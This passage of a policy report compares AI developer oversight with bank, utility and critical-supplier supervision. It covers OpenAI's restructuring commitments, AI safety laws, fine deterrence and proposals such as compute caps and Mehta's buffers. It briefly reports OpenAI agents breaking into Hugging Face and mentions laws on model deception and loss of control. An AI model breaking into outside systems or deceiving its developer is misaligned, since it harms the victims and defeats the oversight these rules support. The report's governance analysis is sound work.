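- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- OpenAI must warn both states before significant changes. California gets notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to give up its control over the company's directors.
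- Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

The memorandum with the California Attorney General also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, set out in a contract between the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI's published release procedure describes a weaker power, under which the committee may intervene but nobody has to ask it first. If the contract requires the committee's approval, releasing a model without that approval would breach the contract. But the memorandum describes the right as "consistent with current practice", which may mean only that the committee can say no. OpenAI had to give the contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish it.

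The rule about considering only the mission binds the company's board and the members of the safety committee. It covers the chief executive, Sam Altman, only in his role as a director, but under OpenAI's procedure the chief executive makes the release decision. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that Altman approves releases as an executive and may therefore consider revenue.

California can enforce the memorandum in the San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general expressly relied on the conditions when they agreed not to object, and reserved the right to go to court. The memorandum sets no fine, so a judge would have to decide how much OpenAI should pay for a breach or order it to comply. The attorneys general lost their strongest threat, blocking the restructuring,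 when the transaction closed.

Officials can enforce the conditions only if they learn of a breach. The company's senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit's board committees must be available twice a year. The state can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review transactions that require the 21 days' notice. It would have to pay for any experts it hired to judge whether a model was safe to release.

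Critics doubted from the start that the conditions would change much. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). But Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, welcomed the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt releases.

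Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, said her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to the campaign group Not for Private Gain. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that either office had gone to court over the conditions. The release of GPT-6 Astra would be a natural subject for one of the quarterly meetings, since OpenAI's announcements did not mention the committee's approval.

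### Named executives: the British model

American law holds executives less accountable than directors' formal duties suggest. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. A head of safety who hid serious test failures from the board could therefore face a claim, but shareholders would have to prove bad faith, as they would against a director.

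After the financial crisis, the British Parliament found that senior bankers could escape blame because nobody could show who had been responsible for what. It responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in 2016 and later covered insurers and most other financial firms.

Under the regime, a regulator must approve anyone before they take a senior post, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. The firm gives the regulator a signed statement of that person's responsibilities and a map showing that every required duty is assigned to someone. If the firm then breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulator can take action against them for failing to take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

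The regulator has to prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. Parliament had originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but dropped this before the regime began. The sanctions include unlimited fines, public censure and a ban from the industry. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence, with up to seven years in prison.

Firms must certify every year that staff below the senior managers who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules apply to nearly everyone.

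The case of TSB, a British bank, resembles an AI release fairly closely. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system before it was ready, and many could not reach their accounts for days. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had relied on a supplier's assurance of its own readiness without checking it thoroughly enough. A regulator could similarly ask who owned the decision in the invented release, and what that person did after learning that 6 attacks in 100 had succeeded.

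In an earlier case, in 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify the whistleblower behind an anonymous letter criticising a colleague, but he kept his job.

The evidence that the regime changed behaviour is encouraging but thin. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual conduct. But firms have good reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work, and the evaluation had no comparison group of banks outside the regime. Regulators have completed only a handful of cases against senior managers, which supporters say is what one would expect if managers became more careful. It could also mean that the rules are hard to enforce.

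Personal responsibility also has drawbacks. Managers may spend their time compiling evidence that they acted reasonably. The blame can also fall on someone below the most senior level, and Abarca was the only person regulators fined over TSB's failure. In 2025 the British government proposed simplifying the regime, partly because approvals were slow and expensive.

No AI law has a full counterpart. The closest is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers should define who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks the most serious risks, up to board level, but it sets no personal penalties. Illinois's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to assess a developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Illinois and New York also require companies to name contacts, but those people only have to answer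 officials' inquiries. In its legal framework, OpenAI assigns compliance to two companies, OpenAI OpCo in the United States and OpenAI Ireland in Europe, and names no individual.

### Four laws for AI developers

Tallarita, a Harvard professor, doubted that any corporate design could contain the profit motive. According to Board Agenda, he concluded in 2023 that private governance could help only during a transition. He thought governments would have to control catastrophic risks themselves. The laws passed since then mostly require companies to publish their own rules and follow them.

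California's law came first, followed by New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' Senate Bill 315. The three share most of their definitions. Their main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the Code of Practice is a recognised way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

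| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow one's own framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, for companies that signed the code |
| Publication of changes | Within 30 days, with reasons | Within 30 days, with reasons | Within 30 days, with reasons | To the EU's AI Office within 5 business days; public summary where needed |
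| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Safety staff, who can sue | None in the act itself | Safety staff | EU whistleblower directive |
| Audits | None required | None required | Independent audit every year, from 2028 | Outside testing of many models, but no yearly compliance audit |
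| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the main duties in 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

Legislators weakened some of these provisions before they took effect. In California, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, according to a bill analysis from the state legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a similar cut in New York, where the fines had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

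Under SB 53's narrower definition of an incident, OpenAI may have had no duty to tell California that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The law's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and the breach physically hurt no one. It counts a model's deception of its developer if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. The European code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the event better.

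Illinois goes furthest on audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to require an independent one. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules address some of the complaints about the voluntary White House Accord, which does not define conflicts of interest. But the auditor, like Anthropic's yearly reviewer, checks compliance and does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

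### Which overrides break the law

These laws treat the kinds of override in the invented case differently. The chief executive can lawfully reject the review group's advice if the framework lets the chief executive decide. Skipping a required review probably breaks the duty to follow the framework. Loosening the biology threshold on 20 February is lawful if the company publishes the new text and its reasons by about 22 March, three weeks after the release. Changing the comparison group in the test is lawful unless the company then makes a materially misleading statement about the risk. Even then, the state laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

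California is strictest about companies removing people who object. An employee must first show that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues and must consider the effect on other employees who might speak up. Illinois and New York do not allow private lawsuits under their acts, according to Wilson Sonsini's comparison of the three states.

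The limits of SB 53's whistleblower protection matter for the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn. The act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose information to state or federal authorities, to people with authority over them, or to colleagues with the power to investigate. Tomek Korbak's warnings to his managers might qualify if he reasonably believed they revealed a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. His messages to METR, an outside organisation, probably would not, although California's general whistleblower law might help him in other ways.

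A company also chooses which document it is legally bound to follow. OpenAI chose its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025. OpenAI's rule about halting development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, so breaking it would not necessarily violate SB 53. The Frontier Governance Framework does forbid deployment when residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it doesn't define those levels numerically, and the attorney general would have to prove that the risk exceeded them.

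### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement did not apply to this model. An enforcement case could therefore depend heavily on the wording of the developer's own framework.

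The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but it appears not to have fined any by early December. It can also demand information, test models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. The three state laws do not give their attorneys general these powers. The Commission's investigations often take years, so four months is too short to judge its enforcement.

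New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write further rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Those rules could make New York's requirements stricter than the text of the act suggests.

California exempts incident reports and whistleblower complaints from its public records law, so the public will learn little from individual reports. From 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries without names. A summary could show, for example, that developers reported twelve incidents, but not whether one company was responsible for ten.

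### Whether a fine would deter an override

Suppose a company has an annual turnover of $50 billion, roughly the rate that OpenAI reportedly reached in November 2026. A new product will bring in 5% of that, or $2.5 billion a year, so delaying it for a month costs about $208 million in sales. The company's framework requires the delay, but executives are considering whether to release the product anyway.

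The largest possible European fine is 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion. The expected fine exceeds the $208 million gain only if the chance of having to pay that maximum is above about 14% (208 ÷ 1,500). An executive who looked only at the money would break the rule if they thought that chance was one in ten.

Under California's law, the company would still gain about $207 million even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine for one violation. The state would have to prove about 208 separate violations to cancel the gain. Adding the maximum fines for a first violation in New York and Illinois would bring the total to $3 million. The penalties that legislators removed would not have canceled the gain either, since a $10 million fine is less than 5% of it.

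The European figure probably overstates deterrence, because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. If the likely fine were a tenth of the maximum, or $150 million, the company would gain by breaking the rule even if it were certain to be caught. The fine also depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours a company that is growing quickly. If turnover had tripled from $16.7 billion, the maximum would be only $500 million, and the chance of paying it would have to exceed 42% to deter the company. A fine imposed four years later would deter it even less.

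Other omissions have the opposite effect. The $208 million is revenue, and a company that keeps 40 cents of each dollar as profit would give up only $83 million by waiting. That lowers the threshold from 14% to under 6%. The company would also still receive part of the revenue, because some customers would buy the product a month later, though a rival that launched first could keep other customers for years.

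Liability to victims could matter far more than any fine. If an early release raised the chance of a $20 billion judgment by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $200 million, nearly as much as the month's sales. But victims would have to prove that the model contributed to their injuries, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Legislators may also limit such claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, proposed to shield developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

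After a proven violation, the company could also lose business customers, government contracts and staff, or the Commission could order it to withdraw the model from the European market. These losses are hard to estimate, but a large developer would probably fear them more than a $1 million fine.

The calculation also treats the company as one person, but the company pays the fine, perhaps after the executive who approved the release has collected a bonus and left. A British-style regime would put some of the cost on that executive. Delaware law already does so in one narrow situation, when directors or officers knowingly break the law, because that breaches their duty of loyalty even if the company profits. If the executives wrote this calculation down and then released the product, a shareholder who obtained the memo would have most of the evidence needed to sue them.

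## How systemically important firms are supervised

Systemic supervision is continuous official oversight of a firm whose failure would harm many others. Bank supervisors read a large bank's internal reports while it is still taking risks and can order changes before anyone loses money, whereas lawsuits and fines usually come after the harm is done. This supervision covers board committees, reporting lines and the approval of new products, which AI developers still mostly arrange as they like.

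### Inside a large American bank

Designation officially brings a named firm under systemic supervision. Most large American banks do not need to be designated, because the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, applies stricter rules to any bank holding company with average assets of $100 billion or more. Eight of the largest, including JPMorgan Chase, are also designated as global systemically important banks, based on their size, complexity and links to other firms.

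*Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (eCFR, 2014) requires the bank's board to have a committee that deals only with risk, meets at least quarterly and keeps records of its decisions. The committee's chair cannot have worked for the bank in the previous three years, and at least one member must have experience of managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The bank must also have a chief risk officer who reports to both the committee and the chief executive, and whose pay does not discourage an objective view of the risks.

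Requiring a committee and a risk officer may not reduce risk by itself, as the Cleveland study found, but the rules also require specific decisions. The full board must approve, at least once a year, how much risk of running short of cash the bank may take. Senior managers must check a significant new product against that limit before launching it. The bank must also have, and rehearse, a plan for a cash crisis that sets out the team in charge, the triggers and the decision process. The risk committee must approve any material revision of the plan before it takes effect.

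Each large bank has a dedicated team of examiners that meets its executives, reads its internal risk reports and compares it with similar banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which licenses national banks, has long stationed examiners inside the largest ones. Examiners learn a lot this way, but they can also come to share the bank's point of view. A 2009 review by the finance professor David Beim, commissioned by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found the New York Fed's supervisors too deferential to the banks.

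When examiners find a problem, they send the bank a confidential "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. In a letter to Silicon Valley Bank, for example, the Federal Reserve (2022) gave management 45 days to respond in writing. Although a finding is not a formal order, a bank that neglects it risks a lower rating, which can restrict its acquisitions, and then an enforcement action. Confidentiality makes bankers more willing to speak openly, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether supervisors follow up.

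Supervisors can restrict a bank's growth to make it fix its governance. In 2018, after Wells Fargo's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from holding more assets than it had at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its governance and risk management. The limit lasted more than seven years.

### Stress tests, capital and plans for failure

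In a stress test, the Federal Reserve invents a severe recession and estimates how much each large bank would lose in it. The banks supply detailed data on their loans and investments, but the Federal Reserve runs its own models, so a bank cannot improve its result by choosing a more lenient model. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must have. Capital is the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders lose anything.

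Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, weighted by risk. It must hold capital of at least 4.5% of that amount, or $4.5 billion. If its losses in the stress test and its planned dividends would together reduce its capital by 3% of those assets, it needs another $3 billion as a buffer. If it is also systemically important, it might need a further $1.5 billion. Its total requirement would then be $9 billion, and buffers would make up half of it.

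A bank that falls into its buffer can stay open, but the rules automatically limit its dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses. If this bank's capital fell to $6.5 billion, it could pay out at most 20% of its recent income. Because the limits cover bonuses, an executive who wanted the bank to take more risk would have a personal reason to watch its capital.

Capital rules also add a cost to ordinary decisions, even if no examiner objects. If a bank moves $10 billion from assets with a 20% risk weight to assets with a 100% weight, its risk-weighted assets rise by $8 billion. At a 9% capital requirement, it needs $720 million more capital. If shareholders expect a 10% return, the riskier assets must earn at least $72 million more a year to be worthwhile.

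The largest banks must also write resolution plans, or "living wills", which describe how they could fail without a public rescue. In these plans, the banks map their legal entities, funding and essential services for the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. If the two regulators jointly reject a plan and the bank does not fix it, they can raise the bank's capital requirement, restrict its growth and eventually order it to sell businesses. In December 2016, they barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank businesses until it fixed its plan, which it did within months.

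Resolution planning can make a bank simplify itself long before a crisis, but officials may still not use the plan when a crisis comes. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse but arranged a takeover by UBS instead, because they feared that following the plan would set off a wider crisis.

### Why banks obey

A bank cannot take deposits without a state licence, and most customers would leave if it lost state deposit insurance. In a panic, it may also need to borrow from the central bank. This support exposes the public to some of the bank's risk, which gives officials a strong reason to inspect it.

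In the United States, if a bank engages in an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the FDIC can end its deposit insurance and its regulator can order it to stop, according to a rule published in the Federal Register (2026). An emergency order can take effect before the legal proceedings end. Regulators can fine individuals as well as the bank, and can ban individuals from the industry.

Supervisors' most severe powers are hard to use on the largest banks, since ending such a bank's deposit insurance could cause the crisis that supervision is meant to prevent. A limit on growth or dividends is more credible because the bank can keep serving customers. Supervisors can apply a limit quickly when a bank's capital falls below a set level, whereas a dispute over whether its board is effective can take months.

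### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was under this stricter supervision when it failed in March 2023. It served mainly technology companies and their investors, and its assets grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and management expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. California closed the bank on 10 March.

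The Federal Reserve's (2023) review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank blamed the bank's executives and directors first, but also found that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action". Supervisors had rated the bank's management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, although they had been describing weak risk management in their letters since 2019.

A more experienced team took over in 2021, after the bank passed $100 billion. In November it issued six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers asked for it. The team considered downgrading the bank's governance at the same time but decided it needed more evidence, because colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. In May 2022 it issued three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit, and in August it lowered the rating.

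That rating should normally have led to a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement. Supervisors were still drafting it when the bank failed nearly seven months later. They had delayed it partly to consider whether upcoming examinations would add anything to it. The Federal Reserve also found that its staff had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before acting.

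For much of this time, the bank did not have the chief risk officer it was required to have. The previous one left in April 2022, after supervisors and the bank had both concluded that the officer lacked the experience for a bank of that size, and the bank did not find a successor until December. Supervisors could have cited a violation but chose not to because the bank was looking for a replacement.

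Meanwhile, the bank changed how it measured its risks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, in April 2022 it began to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer. This made its exposure to interest rates look smaller and temporarily ended a breach of its limit, although it had sold none of the bonds. In October it changed two assumptions in its own liquidity test, which reduced the estimated cash it would need in a 30-day crisis by about $13 billion, equal to about 70% of the roughly $18 billion shortfall the test had shown at the end of August.

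Supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to examine them in the following year's review. The Federal Reserve could not establish why management made them, but concluded that a bank should not get back within its limits by changing a model's assumptions. One interest-rate measure had breached its limit for years. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that management had told the full board.

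The bank had 31 open findings when it closed. By my count, about a dozen concerned computer systems and data, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned the interest-rate models. Examiners had noticed problems with interest-rate risk in 2020 and 2021 but issued no finding about them until November 2022. They had put off a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023.

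People disagree about why supervisors were so slow. The Federal Reserve partly blames a 2018 law, and its own decisions in applying it, for loosening the rules on banks of this size. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) puts more weight on supervisors' failure to enforce the rules that still applied. The second explanation has better evidence, since the Federal Reserve's review describes a vacancy that supervisors did not cite and an apparent breach of the 30-day cash requirement. The review also says that stricter rules might not have saved the bank. Staffing probably mattered too. Between 2016 and 2022, American banks' assets grew by 37% while the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff shrank by 3%, so each supervisor had about 41% more assets to cover.

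The stress test would not have helped either. Silicon Valley Bank was not due to take its first one until 2024, and interest rates fell in the main scenario that the Federal Reserve published in February 2023.

In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC concluded from the failure that their examiners should put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, processes and documents. A rule that took effect on 2 November requires this. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance. Opponents argued that weak procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, but the agencies said this did not match their experience.

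The case of Silicon Valley Bank partly supports each side. A long list of computer problems probably distracted attention from the bonds. But the May 2022 findings on the board, risk management and audit were among the supervisors' best warnings, and they came while the bank's profits still looked good. An examiner who first had to show likely financial harm might have waited even longer.

### Power and water companies

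Unlike banks, which compete with one another, a power or water company usually has its area to itself. A firm with utility status holds a licence or franchise and in return accepts legal duties such as continuous service and price control. In most American states, a public commission sets the prices that privately owned power companies charge. Each company must serve everyone in its area who meets the standard terms, and it generally needs permission to stop.

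The commission sets prices so that the company can expect to recover its reasonable costs and earn a fair return on its investments:

yearly revenue = running costs + depreciation + allowed return × (investment − past depreciation)

Suppose a regulated utility spends $100 million burying power lines in hills prone to wildfires, and the lines should last 20 years. With an allowed return of 8%, customers would pay $5 million for depreciation and $8 million for the return in the first year. Shareholders earn money from the safety work, so the utility has much less reason to avoid it than a firm that rivals could undercut. The utility may even want to build too much, an incentive that the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962. This incentive is one reason commissions can refuse to let a utility recover wasteful spending.

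Charging customers for safety through prices does not guarantee that a company will spend the money on it. In 2010 a Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. An audit for the state commission later found that over many years the company had collected over $100 million more for gas safety and operations than it had spent on them. Federal investigators also criticised the commission's oversight. In 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire that its equipment had started.

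PG&E kept its franchise after both disasters because millions of people still needed power. As with the largest banks, a regulator can hardly withdraw the licence of a firm that nobody can replace. England deals with this problem through special administration, in which a court appoints an administrator to run a failing water company so that customers keep their supply.

### Firms that are neither banks nor utilities

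Governments have extended parts of bank supervision to other companies, mostly where those companies could disrupt the financial system.

| Regime | Firms designated | What officials can order |
|---|---|---|
| US non-bank financial companies | AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife, in 2013 and 2014; none of them still designated after 2018 | Federal Reserve supervision, with rules on capital, liquidity, risk management and resolution plans |
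| US financial market utilities | Eight in 2012, including CLS Bank, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Depository Trust Company | Risk standards, yearly examinations, and a halt to changes that could increase risk |
| UK critical third parties | Companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, in July 2026 | Resilience rules, information, corrective action, and limits on serving financial firms |
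| EU critical technology providers | 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and SAP | Information and inspections, backed by daily penalties; recommendations on risk |

The first regime is the closest to full bank supervision and has been the least successful. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American financial regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, can place a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the Secretary's. The Council must find that the company's distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability.

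MetLife, a life insurer, sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation. She ruled that the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, and had ignored what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in 2018. The council released GE Capital in 2016, after the company sold more than half its assets. That was arguably a success, because a smaller company was less dangerous. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, before the Federal Reserve finished its capital rules for designated insurers.

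In March 2026 the council proposed to make designation harder. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), regulators would first try to deal with a risky activity across the whole market. The council would consider a single company only if that failed, and would then have to show that the benefits justified the costs, considering how likely the company was to get into trouble. The company would also have a chance to fix the problem first. A threat would have to be serious enough to inflict "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy", a higher bar than in 2023.

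The likelihood test could matter a lot. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and designation would halve the chance of failure but cost the company $300 million a year. If the chance without designation is 1 in 1,000 a year, designation prevents $250 million of expected damage a year, which is less than it costs, so it fails the test. If the chance is 1 in 500, designation prevents $500 million a year and passes. Nobody can measure the probability of such a rare event that precisely, so a company with good economists and lawyers could fight a designation for years.

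Insurers and asset managers welcomed the proposal, which would make designation "all but impossible", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026). The council had already made designation harder in 2019 and easier again in 2023, and when the rules change with each administration, companies have good reason to wait for the next one.

Financial market utilities, the companies that settle payments and trades between financial firms, have been much less controversial. Unlike power companies, they do not face price controls. A designated utility must give its supervisor 60 days' notice before it changes its rules or operations in a way that could materially affect risk, and it cannot go ahead if the supervisor objects. This is stronger than California's requirement for AI developers, which lets them disclose a change after making it. In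 return, these utilities can get accounts at the Federal Reserve and, in unusual circumstances, emergency loans.

The British and European regimes apply to technology companies that many financial firms depend on. In Britain, the Treasury designates these companies by regulation, generally on the advice of the financial regulators. It considers how many firms use a supplier and how important the services are (HM Treasury, 2024). The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Bank of England and two other regulators now oversee these suppliers' plans for preventing and recovering from disruption. They can publicly censure a supplier and, as a last resort, stop it from serving financial firms, though that would be difficult to do to a cloud provider that hundreds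 of banks use.

European overseers can inspect a designated supplier and demand information. If it refuses, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months, which could total about half a per cent of a year's turnover. The overseers can only recommend changes to how the supplier manages risk, but national regulators can eventually tell banks to stop using a supplier that ignores their advice.

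Some of these suppliers belong to groups that also develop frontier AI. FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the government to designate AI providers as well as cloud providers. But British oversight covers only a supplier's systemic services to finance, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). Regulators can ask Google Cloud how it would restore a bank's systems after a failure, but they have no say under these rules over whether Google DeepMind releases a model.

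## Applying systemic supervision to AI developers

A government that wanted a say over a model's release would first need leverage over the developer. Banks depend on the state for licences, deposit insurance and emergency loans, but an AI developer can train and sell a model in the United States without any of these. Some tools of bank supervision would work on developers without this leverage, but others would need a substitute for it.

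### Testing each tool

| Supervisory tool | What it needs | Do AI developers supply it? | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation of named firms | A measure of the harm a firm could do to others | Partly: officials can count computing power and spending, but neither measures danger directly | A threshold for compute or research spending, plus case-by-case decisions |
| Resident examiners | A legal right to see documents and question staff | Only by agreement with the company | Access as a condition of a new licence or of government contracts |
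| Capital requirements | Losses that fall mainly on the firm | No, because outsiders would bear the worst losses | Compulsory insurance, or limits on what a model may do |
| Stress tests | An accepted way to turn a shock into an estimated loss | Partly: testers can simulate attacks, but cannot convert the results into an agreed probability | Tests that the supervisor designs and runs |
| Plans for failure | A way to close the firm while essential services continue | Partly: a company can switch off a model, but cannot recall a stolen copy | Rehearsed shutdown plans |
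| Notice before changes | Written rules and a supervisor who may object | Yes, because large developers already publish frameworks | None needed beyond a law that grants the right to object |
| Limits on growth | A quantity that officials can count and cap | Yes, in the form of computing power | Caps enforced through chip sellers and cloud companies, or export licences |
| Withdrawal of a licence | A privilege the firm cannot do without | No | A new licence to train or deploy large models |
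| Price control | Customers with no other supplier | No, because developers compete | None |

Capital transfers worst, because no developer could hold enough of it to absorb the cost of an epidemic.

Control over compute is probably the strongest substitute for the leverage that officials get from a bank's dependence on the state. Anthropic leases a great deal of computing power, so a law could require its suppliers to check for a licence before renting it a large cluster. Google and xAI run their own data centres, so officials would have to reach them through the companies that sell chips. Government contracts give officials less leverage, because a developer that sells mainly to businesses and consumers could give them up.

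Insurance would give an outside company a financial stake in the accuracy of a developer's risk estimates. In the invented case, the original filters left 0.0012 expected biological attacks a year, against a tolerance of 0.0001. If an attack cost $100 billion, the expected loss from the excess risk would be $110 million a year, or about $8 million over the four-week delay. The company in the earlier example of fines would lose about $83 million in profit by waiting a month, so a fair premium would not persuade it to wait. The two sums would match only if an attack cost about $1 trillion, which no insurer could pay. If the law made cover compulsory, an insurer could have more influence by refusing it until engineers repaired the filters.

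### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable the model. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials had lifted both restrictions by the end of July, after informal negotiations.

A state can therefore stop a model within weeks of its release without any supervisory regime. Stopping a model is a far stronger sanction than a $1 million fine under California law. But export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from certain foreign buyers, and they contain no general test of whether a model is safe enough to sell. Anthropic had to negotiate its return to the market, and its rivals had no published rules showing how their next models would be treated.

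Suppose one government reviews every model for 30 days before release, and another suspends one model in four for 120 days without warning. The average delay is the same, but a company can plan its launch around the review. Under the second system, customers may lose a model after they have built products on it, and investors cannot tell whether the next release will go four months without revenue. Unpredictable action also weakens a careful board's case for more testing, because its members cannot show that another four weeks would make a suspension less likely.

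Officials may still have had good reason to worry about Fable 5, and an improvised stop is better than none if a model is dangerous enough. Thomas thinks the developers did not believe this approach was working, and that by July the government did not either.

### Mehta's buffers for AI

If capital cannot absorb the harm from a model, a supervisor could instead restrict the model until its developer has tested it better. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) develops such a scheme for models that developers use internally. These are often the most capable versions, and most existing rules apply only when a company releases a product.

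Officials would designate some laboratories as systemically important AI institutions, by analogy with the largest banks. They would consider a laboratory's capabilities, its concentration of computing power and how much other systems depend on it. A designated laboratory would face stricter requirements because of its overall size and influence, regardless of how any single model scored. Mehta sets no numerical threshold for designation, so a company could dispute its designation much as MetLife disputed its own.

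A government coordinator would also collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures, and send them to expert groups that already have response plans. If the same trick defeated the safeguards at two laboratories, the coordinator would see that they shared a weakness, which neither laboratory could tell on its own.

Three measures would determine how tightly a laboratory must control a model. Effective compute-at-risk, or ECAR, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

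ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model. A model isolated from other systems would otherwise score almost nothing, so Mehta sets a minimum reach for very capable models, since someone could quickly connect one to other systems.

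The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model. It discounts the work of testers who depend on the developer or have limited access:

weighted red-team hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

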